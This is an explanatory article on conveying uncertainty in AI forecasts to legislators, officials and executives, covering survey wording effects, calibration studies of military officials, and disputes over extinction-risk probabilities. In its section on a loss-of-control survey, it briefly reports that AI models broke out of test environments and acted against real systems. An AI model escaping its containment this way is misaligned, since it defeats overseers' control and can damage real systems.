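# Communicating AI forecast uncertainty to policymakers and executives

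## What an AI forecast says and who has to act on it

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or what damage it will cause, by some future date, usually with a probability attached. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the companies that build the systems all make such forecasts. Legislators, officials and company leaders use them to decide on regulation, spending and safety precautions, but most see only a summary, briefing or headline that leaves out much of the forecaster's uncertainty. Intelligence agencies, weather services and climate scientists struggled with this problem for decades before AI forecasters faced it, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

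### The parts of a forecast

A forecaster might write, "There is a 50% chance that AI does X by the end of 2030, if nobody deliberately slows development." This forecast contains an event (AI does X), a date, a probability and a condition. It also has a source, the forecaster, whose methods and record a careful reader would want to know. Changing any of these makes it a different forecast, even if the probability stays at 50%.

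The definition of the event causes the most trouble. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked what looks like the same question in two ways. They asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Both versions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the gap is hard to explain, and Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. Some people may have read the occupations version as requiring adoption anyway, or it may have mattered that the occupations group had first thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has heard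 only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" does not know that the same survey also produced a date of 2116.

The wording of the question also shifts the date. Half of the respondents got a year and estimated the probability, while the other half got a probability and estimated the year. For the task version, the 50% point was 34 years away when respondents estimated probabilities and 17 years away when they estimated years. The survey team weighted the two formats equally because it had no evidence about which is more accurate.

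Conditions are the easiest part to drop, because they tend to sit in a separate sentence. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that appeared in April 2025, came with a forecast of when the leading AI company would internally develop a "superhuman coder". In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the forecasters assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply-chain disruption and no slowdown, whether a government imposed it or the companies chose it. (The word "internally" matters too: such a system could exist for some time before the public saw it.)

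A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is awkward for a government reader, because the government is one of the parties that could cause one. Suppose the forecast gives AI a 50% chance of doing X by the end of 2030 if there is no slowdown. An adviser puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, and thinks AI would then have only a 20% chance of doing X by that date. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. A minister who quotes the 50% without the condition is assuming there will be no slowdown, even though the minister may have to decide whether to cause one.

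Other conditions concern evidence that has yet to come in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for governments, describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon speed up so much that six years' worth (2018 to 2024) would fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The estimate "increased to 18%" for scenarios in which AI systems outdo human researchers on month-long projects. Readers have to go slowly to work out whose estimate this is, because the text says only "forecasters". It is presumably the superforecasters', since 18% would not be an increase from 20%.

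### Median, mode, interval and calibration

A single date such as 2030 summarizes a distribution, which is the set of possible outcomes and the probability the forecaster gives each one. Suppose the invented forecaster, writing on 1 January 2027 and still assuming no slowdown, has this distribution in mind.

| When AI first does X | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
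| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 14% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 | 7% | 57% |
| 2032 | 6% | 63% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 75% |
| 2036–2040 | 8% | 83% |
| 2041–2050 | 7% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The median date is the end of 2030, when the running total of probability reaches 50%. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. Both come from the same table, though they sound like rival forecasts. Although 2028 is the most likely year, the forecaster gives only a 26% chance that X will have happened by the end of it. An 80% interval leaves out 10% at each end, so here it runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050. An average date can't be calculated because the forecast includes the possibility that X never happens, and "never" has no date.

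The invented numbers are close to real ones. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead forecaster of AI 2027, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The distribution peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance by then, and has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord, an Oxford researcher, thinks no single number sums this up, because nearly everyone who is told "four years" will hear "three to five". He imagines that a smart policymaker who had the whole curve explained would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord prefers that summary to "four years" but admits that it understates the forecast. It does so by quite a lot, because an even chance within about four years is a strong claim that a government could act on.

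A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, as Fischhoff (2012) points out in *Communicating Uncertainty*. A 50% forecast that AI will do X by the end of 2030 is consistent with either result. A set of forecasts can be tested for calibration: things given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. American rain forecasts meet this standard, but the foreign-policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were overconfident. Intervals can be tested the same way, so a forecaster whose 80% intervals miss the truth much more than a fifth of the time is overconfident. The AI events people care most about will happen once or not at all, so a reader has to judge the forecaster on smaller questions that are answered sooner, and hope that the skill carries over.

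### Probability, confidence and disagreement

The table does not show how good the reasoning behind it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use the example of an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election. The analyst may be relying on a rigorous study that found the race level, or may know nothing about the race and see no reason to favour either side. The probability is the same in both cases, but the analytic confidence, meaning the quality of the basis for that probability, is very different. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, similarly distinguish direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence for it.

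Forecasters' confidence can change even when their probabilities barely do. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for the AI Futures Model, a successor to the AI 2027 forecast, gave dates only slightly earlier than before, but the forecasters' models and evidence had improved, and they felt "somewhat more confident". A reader who followed only the headline year would have missed these changes.

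A judgement can be very probable and still carry low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but the CIA could not find the programme's other parts, so he offered the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided against a strike. A National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels (2024) treats this kind of pairing as nonsense, giving the example of a "low confidence" judgement that an invasion is "almost certainly" coming tomorrow. Friedman and Zeckhauser's defence of the pairing is more convincing, because a strong prior belief can coexist with thin evidence on the case in hand. A doctor who calls a rare disease very unlikely before running any tests is in the same position. Still, the pairing confuses people. Senior readers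 of US intelligence complained when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence, and *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for American intelligence agencies, now forbids combining them that way.

Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that a reasonable person could hold, and the chance that more work would change the estimate. The last element affects when to act. The Syrian reactor was years from producing weapons material and there was more to learn, so there was little harm in waiting. The two researchers gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College short invented cases. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were inside a compound at either 60% or 75%, and the descriptions of evidence, disagreement and likely revision also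 varied at random. Each element of confidence separately affected how the officials judged the proposed action, so they evidently could tell the three apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that the sizes of these effects would not carry over to a real crisis. In the experiment in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), showing non-experts a forecaster's qualitative confidence beside the numerical spread also changed their decisions.

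An average forecast can hide disagreement between experts. If two experts both give X a 50% chance by the end of 2030, their average is 50%, but so is the average of two experts who give it 90% and 10%. A report could print the same sentence for both pairs. The 2047 date in the researcher survey is also an average. The survey team fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and then took the mean of the curves, so the width of the result combines each researcher's own uncertainty with the differences between researchers. Climate scientists with detailed models and good data still get different answers, so disagreement doesn't show that the evidence is poor. People can also agree on the basis of very little evidence.

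The standard case is the hunt for Osama bin Laden. In the spring of 2011, advisers gave President Obama their estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA team leader said 95%, the agency's Michael Morell said 60%, most people were near 80%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama found this more confusing than helpful and settled on fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, show why this was an arithmetic mistake. If 40% and 80% are equally believable, the president should act on a chance of ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%, and anyone who goes lower is implicitly giving the low estimate extra weight. In a 2014 radio interview on WUSF, Friedman suggested giving the president one likelihood, a weighted average of the advisers' views, with a separate statement of confidence.

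That seems right for the decision itself, but an average alone would have hidden why the estimates differed, which a president can use. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his own experience with the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

### From forecaster to decision-maker

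A forecast usually passes through other people before it reaches the person who acts on it. Someone writes a report, then a staff member or journalist reads it and passes on part of it. Van der Bles and colleagues rank the ways of stating uncertainty in descending order: a full distribution, a numerical summary, a rounded figure, a vague phrase, no mention of uncertainty, and an outright denial of it. A forecast tends to move down this list as people pass it on, even when none of them lies. The invented forecast in the table above might enter a report as "50% by 2030, assuming no slowdown", become "around 2030" in a staff memo, and reach the minister as "AI will do X by 2030".

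Some information about uncertainty is lost before experts share the forecast. Fischhoff lists reasons why they don't state their uncertainty: they think it is too obvious to mention, they expect the audience to misunderstand it, they fear being punished for candour, or they were never taught how to express it.

Reports have to combine and shorten their sources, and small facts with large consequences get lost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI with broadly human-level abilities, gives the 2047 date as the median of the most recent large expert survey and cites a 2025 publication. The researchers surveyed had answered in autumn 2023. The two-year gap matters because that median had moved 13 years between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one.

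Staff and journalists have limited space, and some want to support a particular position. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that several news outlets had compared its old modal year with its newer medians, which made the change in its forecasts look larger than it was. The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons is a more serious example. The government wanted a document to support its policy, and an official review later found that the dossier had not made clear enough the warnings in the underlying intelligence assessments about how limited the evidence was.

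Decision-makers lose information too when they interpret forecasts. In 2005, when bird flu threatened, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts for the chance that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years. Most said about 10%. Technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they probably noticed how worried the health experts were and mistook that worry for a high probability. A 10% chance was enough to cause worry because the expected death rate among those infected was 15%. Ord fears that ministers who learn that the range of possible dates is wide will adopt whichever date suits them.

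### Legislators, officials and executives

Legislators have the least time for AI, which is one of dozens of subjects they handle. They get most of their knowledge of it through staff, and they must defend their votes in public against opponents looking for weak points. Fischhoff observes that decision-makers may exaggerate confidence to win a political argument or exaggerate doubt to escape responsibility, and legislators have occasion to do both. Their decisions also take effect slowly. If a bill would need two years to pass and come into force, the relevant figure in the table is the 26% chance that AI does X before then. For American politicians, Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

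Officials can usually spend longer on the question, call the forecaster in and ask what a phrase means. They also have to leave a written record that an inquiry may read years later, which gives them a reason to be cautious. Scholars disagree, though, on whether national security officials lean towards too much certainty or too little, as *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) recounts. An official designing a regulator to last for decades needs the far end of the table, which gives a 25% chance that X comes after 2035 or never.

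Executives can act fastest, and they can reverse a hiring plan or a product launch more easily than a parliament can reverse a statute. The 10% in the table's top row may be the only figure that matters for next year's budget, while a long lease on a data centre depends on most of the others. Executives answer to boards and investors, and at an AI company the forecast is partly about their own product. If the company's leaders could decide to slow down, the condition in the forecast depends on their own decisions.

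## How officials and executives read probabilities

Decision-makers usually have an opinion before they read a forecast. A minister who reads that AI has a 50% chance of doing X by the end of 2030 weighs that number against impressions from earlier demonstrations and news stories. So it matters how well decision-makers judge their own certainty, as well as how they respond to someone else's. Most of the evidence concerns national security officials rather than civilian policymakers or executives, because military colleges can survey a whole class at once.

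### How sure officials are and how often they are right

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports the largest study, by Jeffrey Friedman, a Dartmouth political scientist who has done much of the work on analytic confidence. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving military officers. In most classes over 90% of the students took part, so the results don't just describe those who like answering such questions.

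Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials rated at 90% were true 57% of the time (the article's introduction gives 58%), and statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident. Officials did worse on forecasts than on factual questions, possibly because the forecasts were harder.

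Friedman compared the officials with 775 members of the public who took the same survey as a War College class, and with the thousands of volunteers who forecast world events in the Good Judgment Project.

| Stated chance | True, officials | True, public | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions, so that comparison is only rough. The comparison with the public is more direct and makes the officials look worse.

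Friedman scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. On the statements they rated at 90%, the officials averaged about 0.35. They would have averaged about 0.25 if they had said 57% instead. Answering 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. Over the whole survey, the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25.

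The statements that respondents thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge. But they were too certain, and 96% of them would have done better by moving every answer towards 50%.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown, a bias towards false positives. The wording of particular questions could have caused this, so Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, half might judge whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of them. Friedman suspects that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. An adviser who asks only "Will AI do X by 2030?" therefore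 invites a high answer. It would be safer to list several periods, plus "never", and have the official divide 100% among them.

A short warning about overconfidence improved officials' scores. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a page explaining that earlier classes had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by claiming less certainty. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not see the page (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from more cautious answers. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, although the trained group still did worse than someone answering 50% to every question. Friedman could survey each official only once, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

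These were quick answers with nothing at stake. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts underconfident. An agency's finished assessment and an official's snap judgement may well err in opposite directions, and an official who hears about AI timelines for twenty minutes between meetings is making something closer to a snap judgement.

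### Whether numbers encourage action

A common objection to giving leaders numerical probabilities is that a figure such as 65% makes a guess look scientific, and so encourages them to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 208 officials at the National War College. Each official read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Half the officials got the odds in words such as "likely" and half in percentages such as 65%. All of them rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and for waiting for more information. The researchers also gave the three cases to 1,458 members of the public, and one version of the hostage case to 199 officials at Air University, another military college.

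Percentages did not make any group consistently more willing to act. Among the public, average support for action was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. At Air University, support for action was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. At the War College, support for action was only 0.10 points lower with percentages across all the cases, too little to distinguish from chance. The Air University officials saw only the hostage case with middling odds, and in that case the three groups' results were similar. Support was lower by 0.81 points at Air University, 0.92 at the War College and 0.98 among the public. In the drone and aid cases, the format made little difference to the War College officials.

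The drop in the hostage case may have occurred because the two versions conveyed different levels of risk. The verbal version called civilian casualties "unlikely", while the numerical version put their probability at 35%. Earlier research, which Friedman and colleagues used elsewhere in the study, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so those who read the percentages probably thought the mission was much more dangerous. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount a similar misunderstanding involving President Kennedy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a plan had about a 30% chance of success but wrote that it had "a fair chance", which Kennedy took to mean good odds.

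If the conversion explains the drop, the experiment can't rule out that percentages also pushed people slightly towards action and that the worse-sounding odds hid this effect. A large effect is unlikely given the results. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the percentages made people think harder about the risks or just put them off.

Officials had more trouble with percentages when they had to produce them. In a second experiment, the War College officials and another 1,561 members of the public judged 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or a scale of seven phrases. Officials using percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those using phrases. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those using phrases. The gap in Brier scores shrank to between 6% and 8% when the researchers converted the phrases to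 numbers in other ways, and the better half of the officials did not do clearly worse with percentages. Officials were also overconfident when they used phrases. In Friedman's later study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

An adviser can probably give an official a percentage fairly safely, but asking the official for one is riskier, so the two-minute warning would be worth giving first.

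### Ranges and margins of error

Readers of a forecast with a range must also judge how much to change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, working with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to study policymakers, development staff and researchers. The policymakers initially expected more from aid programmes than the other two groups did and were more certain of their expectations, though they admitted knowing the programmes less well. When participants saw evaluation results, they changed their views more in response to good news than bad and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the margins of error around the results. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt gives that name to the inattention to confidence intervals and notes that people might also overlook other kinds of spread, such as differences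 between studies.

A hypothetical case shows how variance neglect distorts estimates. An official expects an AI tool to save caseworkers 10% of their time, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A trial then finds a saving of only 2%. The textbook method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. If the trial was large and has a standard error of 2 points, it gets 80% of the weight, and the official should now expect a saving of 3.6%. If it was small and has a standard error of 8 points, it gets 20% of the weight, and the official should still expect 8.4%. Someone who ignores the margin of error reaches the same estimate in both cases, perhaps 6%, and so gives the small trial too much weight and the large one too little.

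If officials read forecasts the way they read evaluation results in Vivalt and Coville's study, they would treat "2030, but anything from 2027 to after 2050" much like "2030, give or take a year". This is an extrapolation, because the study did not test forecasts.

Executives also tend to make their own ranges too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) drew on ten years of surveys in which the finance chiefs of American companies gave 80% intervals for the stock market's return over the coming year. The actual return fell inside the interval only 36% of the time. The surveys collected more than 13,300 forecasts, but everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so there were only about forty outcomes, including the 2008 crash. Even so, the gap between 36% and 80% is large. Finance chiefs whose market ranges were too narrow also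 tended to be too sure about their own firms, and their companies invested and borrowed more. An executive who is used to writing narrow ranges may well see an honest AI forecast that spans two decades and conclude that the forecaster hasn't done the work.

### How a 70% forecast leads to the wrong decision

Suppose a department is considering closing its training scheme for caseworkers because AI might be able to do the casework by the end of 2029. Closing the scheme saves $10 million if AI is ready in time. If it isn't, the department has to hire in a hurry, at an extra cost of $40 million. If p is the probability that AI is ready in time, closing the scheme saves money on average only if 10p > 40(1 − p), which means p has to be above 80%.

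A well-calibrated forecaster puts p at 70%. The expected result of closing the scheme is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, a loss of $5 million, so it should stay open. But the department's director has seen an impressive demonstration and privately puts p at 95%. She respects the forecaster, so she gives the two estimates equal weight, averaging them to 82.5%. At that probability, closing seems to bring an expected gain of $1.25 million, and she closes the scheme.

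The director understood the forecast but mistakenly took her own 95% estimate at face value. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials rated at 95% were true 62% of the time. If she had lowered her estimate to 62%, the average would have been 66% and the scheme would have survived.

Overconfidence can also stop a department from acting. Suppose a backup plan costs $9 million and prevents a $20 million loss if AI arrives in time, so it is worth buying if the chance of that is above 45%. A sceptical director who puts the chance at 10% would average that with the forecaster's 70%, get 40%, and reject the plan. But when Friedman's officials gave statements a 10% chance of being true, 32% of them were. If the director's 10% is corrected to 32%, the average rises to 51% and the plan is worth buying. Friedman's figure comes from a general quiz, so it suggests the direction of the correction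 for AI forecasts but can't establish its size.

Friedman advises officials to treat their own 90% as closer to 60%, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. Discounting other people's advice seems wrong when the forecaster has a good record, because shrinking a well-calibrated 70% towards 50% loses information. An adviser should supply the forecaster's record along with the forecast, so that the reader can decide how much to shrink it.

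### Whether studies of the public apply to elites

Most experiments on how people read probabilities use students or paid online volunteers, because senior officials are busy and often refuse. Where researchers have tested both officials and the public, the similarities are strong. In Friedman's survey, the two groups were about equally overconfident, and in the middling hostage case they reacted to percentages in nearly the same way. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's former aid department. The staff responded differently when the same outcomes were presented as gains or as losses, and their ideological leanings affected how they interpreted data. Presumably some of them would also react differently to "a 10% chance of losing control of AI" and "a 90% chance of keeping it".

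Effect sizes carry over less well. Across the three cases in the 2017 experiment, percentages reduced support among the public more than four times as much as among the War College officials, and the officials were much better at estimating probabilities in the second experiment. Experience and colleagues who check the work help in some settings, which may be why the Canadian analysts did so well. It is reasonable to expect officials to share a bias found in students, but not to expect it to be equally large. The evidence is weakest for legislators and the heads of AI companies, who matter most here, because none of these experiments showed them an AI forecast.

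### A survey about losing control of AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked people close to government for their own AI forecasts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, was the sponsor and partner. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods.

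The choice of respondents probably matters more than the sponsor. The think tank invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. As a result, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results describe well-connected Americans who already work on AI, so they can't be generalized to all officials.

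Respondents' median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the two ends. Far fewer expected mass death. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the probability of human extinction within fifty years below 1%.

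Some respondents had trouble with the question format, which asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI arriving, and of the later step to superintelligence. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% date later than their 50% date, and two more gave them in reverse order. These errors suggest that a policy audience can't always read percentile dates easily either, though they may be slips by busy people.

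"Outside human control" could mean several things, and the report paraphrases the survey question without reprinting the questionnaire. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes a much more drastic scenario, in which AI operates beyond human control "with no way to regain it". In the weeks after the survey closed, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems. Those incidents might count as AI outside human control on a loose reading of the question, but they plainly would not on the press release's reading. A respondent could sensibly give 75% to the looser version and 5% to the stricter one, which may explain some of the spread in the answers.

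The press release also states that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which misreports the median probability as a share of respondents. A median of 33% means that about half of them gave 33% or less and about half gave 33% or more. Since a quarter gave 75% or more, the share who thought loss of control more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half. The press release's figure could be roughly right by chance, but it can't be derived from the median.

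Another much-repeated result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people out of 111. Respondents chose ranges, such as 1% to under 5%. For 45% of the 56, the risk fell in a higher range than their limit. For another 16%, both fell in the same range, so it is unclear which was higher. The report's appendix nevertheless includes a heading that "most experts" place the risk above their limit.

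The trade outlet Nextgov covered the survey on the day of its release under the headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The headline matches the survey, in which 87% of respondents gave loss of control a probability of 10% or higher, and "dozens" may even understate the number. But 10% is only a cut-off that the report used for counting, and it is less than a third of the median. The headline also leaves out the ten-year limit. Nextgov could just as accurately have reported that half of the respondents gave 33% or more, that a quarter gave at least 75%, or that a quarter gave no more than 15%. An official who sees only the 10% is likely to remember it as what the experts think. It is also easy to confuse with the result for the catastrophe question, where only about a quarter of respondents gave 10% or more.

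Even an accurate 10% can mean different things to the person giving it and the person hearing it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how people inside AI companies talk about p(doom), their informal term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. In a lab, 10% can be shorthand for having very little idea what an unprecedented technology will do. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from aircraft or medicines, where almost nobody would tolerate 10%. So an official may hear something like a measured failure rate when a researcher is reporting low analytic confidence.

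## Whether to give a probability when the evidence is thin

If a researcher's 10% can mean "I have very little idea", an adviser has to decide whether to pass the number on at all. The choice is hardest for human extinction, where the stakes are highest and the evidence is thinnest. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the best-known case for leaving the number out. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind companies using such forecasts privately, but they object to governments using the forecasts to justify restricting people. A government that bans open releases of AI models, for example, burdens everyone who would have used those models and owes them a reason. A forecaster's 10% is a poor reason unless the forecaster can explain how they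 arrived at it.

The exemption for companies seems too generous. A board can bet its own money on a hunch, but if an AI company misjudges the risk of extinction, people outside the company bear most of the loss.

### Where an extinction estimate could come from

Most risk estimates come from counting how often similar things have happened. A car insurer, for example, looks at the accidents of similar drivers, who form the "reference class". Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20%. For the risk that AI causes human extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

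A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wreck civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

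That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had specialists and superforecasters debate existential risks for months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' written reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

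### Why the track record doesn't settle it

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain their forecasts but have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record doesn't justify this trust when the risks are very small. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet on a mixture of likely and unlikely events, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, reliably showed who was better, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

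Those figures make the problem look worse than it is, because the two forecasters agree on nearly all the events and answer different sets of questions, which adds a lot of noise. The second forecaster's errors would be much easier to detect if all the questions were about very rare events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events is implying a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If each event really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, and the forecaster's error will be evident. But it is hard to find 300 independent events that resemble AI extinction, so this objection depends on the missing reference class.

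Larger probabilities are hard to score too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group of worried experts put it at 20%. If the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. If 2100 arrived without one, the odds would shift in the sceptics' favour by a factor of only 1.25, because they gave that outcome 99.88% and the worried experts gave it 80%.

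Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because, they argue, whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

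### What happens when the number is left out

A decision-maker who gets no probability will still act on an implicit one. Suppose a monitoring scheme costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of an AI accident that does $100 billion of damage. If p is the chance of the accident without the scheme, the scheme saves 0.5 × p × $100 billion on average, so it pays for itself when p is above 4%. An official who accepts the other figures and rejects the scheme to save money is treating p as below 4%.

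Narayanan and Kapoor make some probability judgements themselves. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and a commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. They also mock Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say that is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a cut-off of about 0.015%.

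Numbers also let people check forecasts later. Nobody can mark "AI progress will probably be modest" right or wrong, but a forecaster who gave a 2% chance to something that then happened should explain why the estimate was so low.

Governments also have to rank risks, since they can't prepare for everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of AI forecasts by the research organization RAND, offers a way to do this without precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need preparation. Judging plausibility still takes a rough sense of probability, which is how planners rule out an alien invasion. But it is much easier to defend the claim that a risk's probability is above a low threshold than to defend an estimate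 of 3% over one of 0.38%.

The strongest argument against giving a bare probability is that it doesn't show what to do. A 20% chance of disaster could justify drastic action, but only if the action would reduce that chance. Another commenter on the essay made a related point about asteroids. If everyone expected engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but it would be silly to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. An estimate of extinction risk from AI likewise includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it, and forecasters seldom state that guess.

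### How recent AI forecasts turned out

AI forecasts now have enough of a record to test some of this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines, compares 18 months of forecasts with events. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

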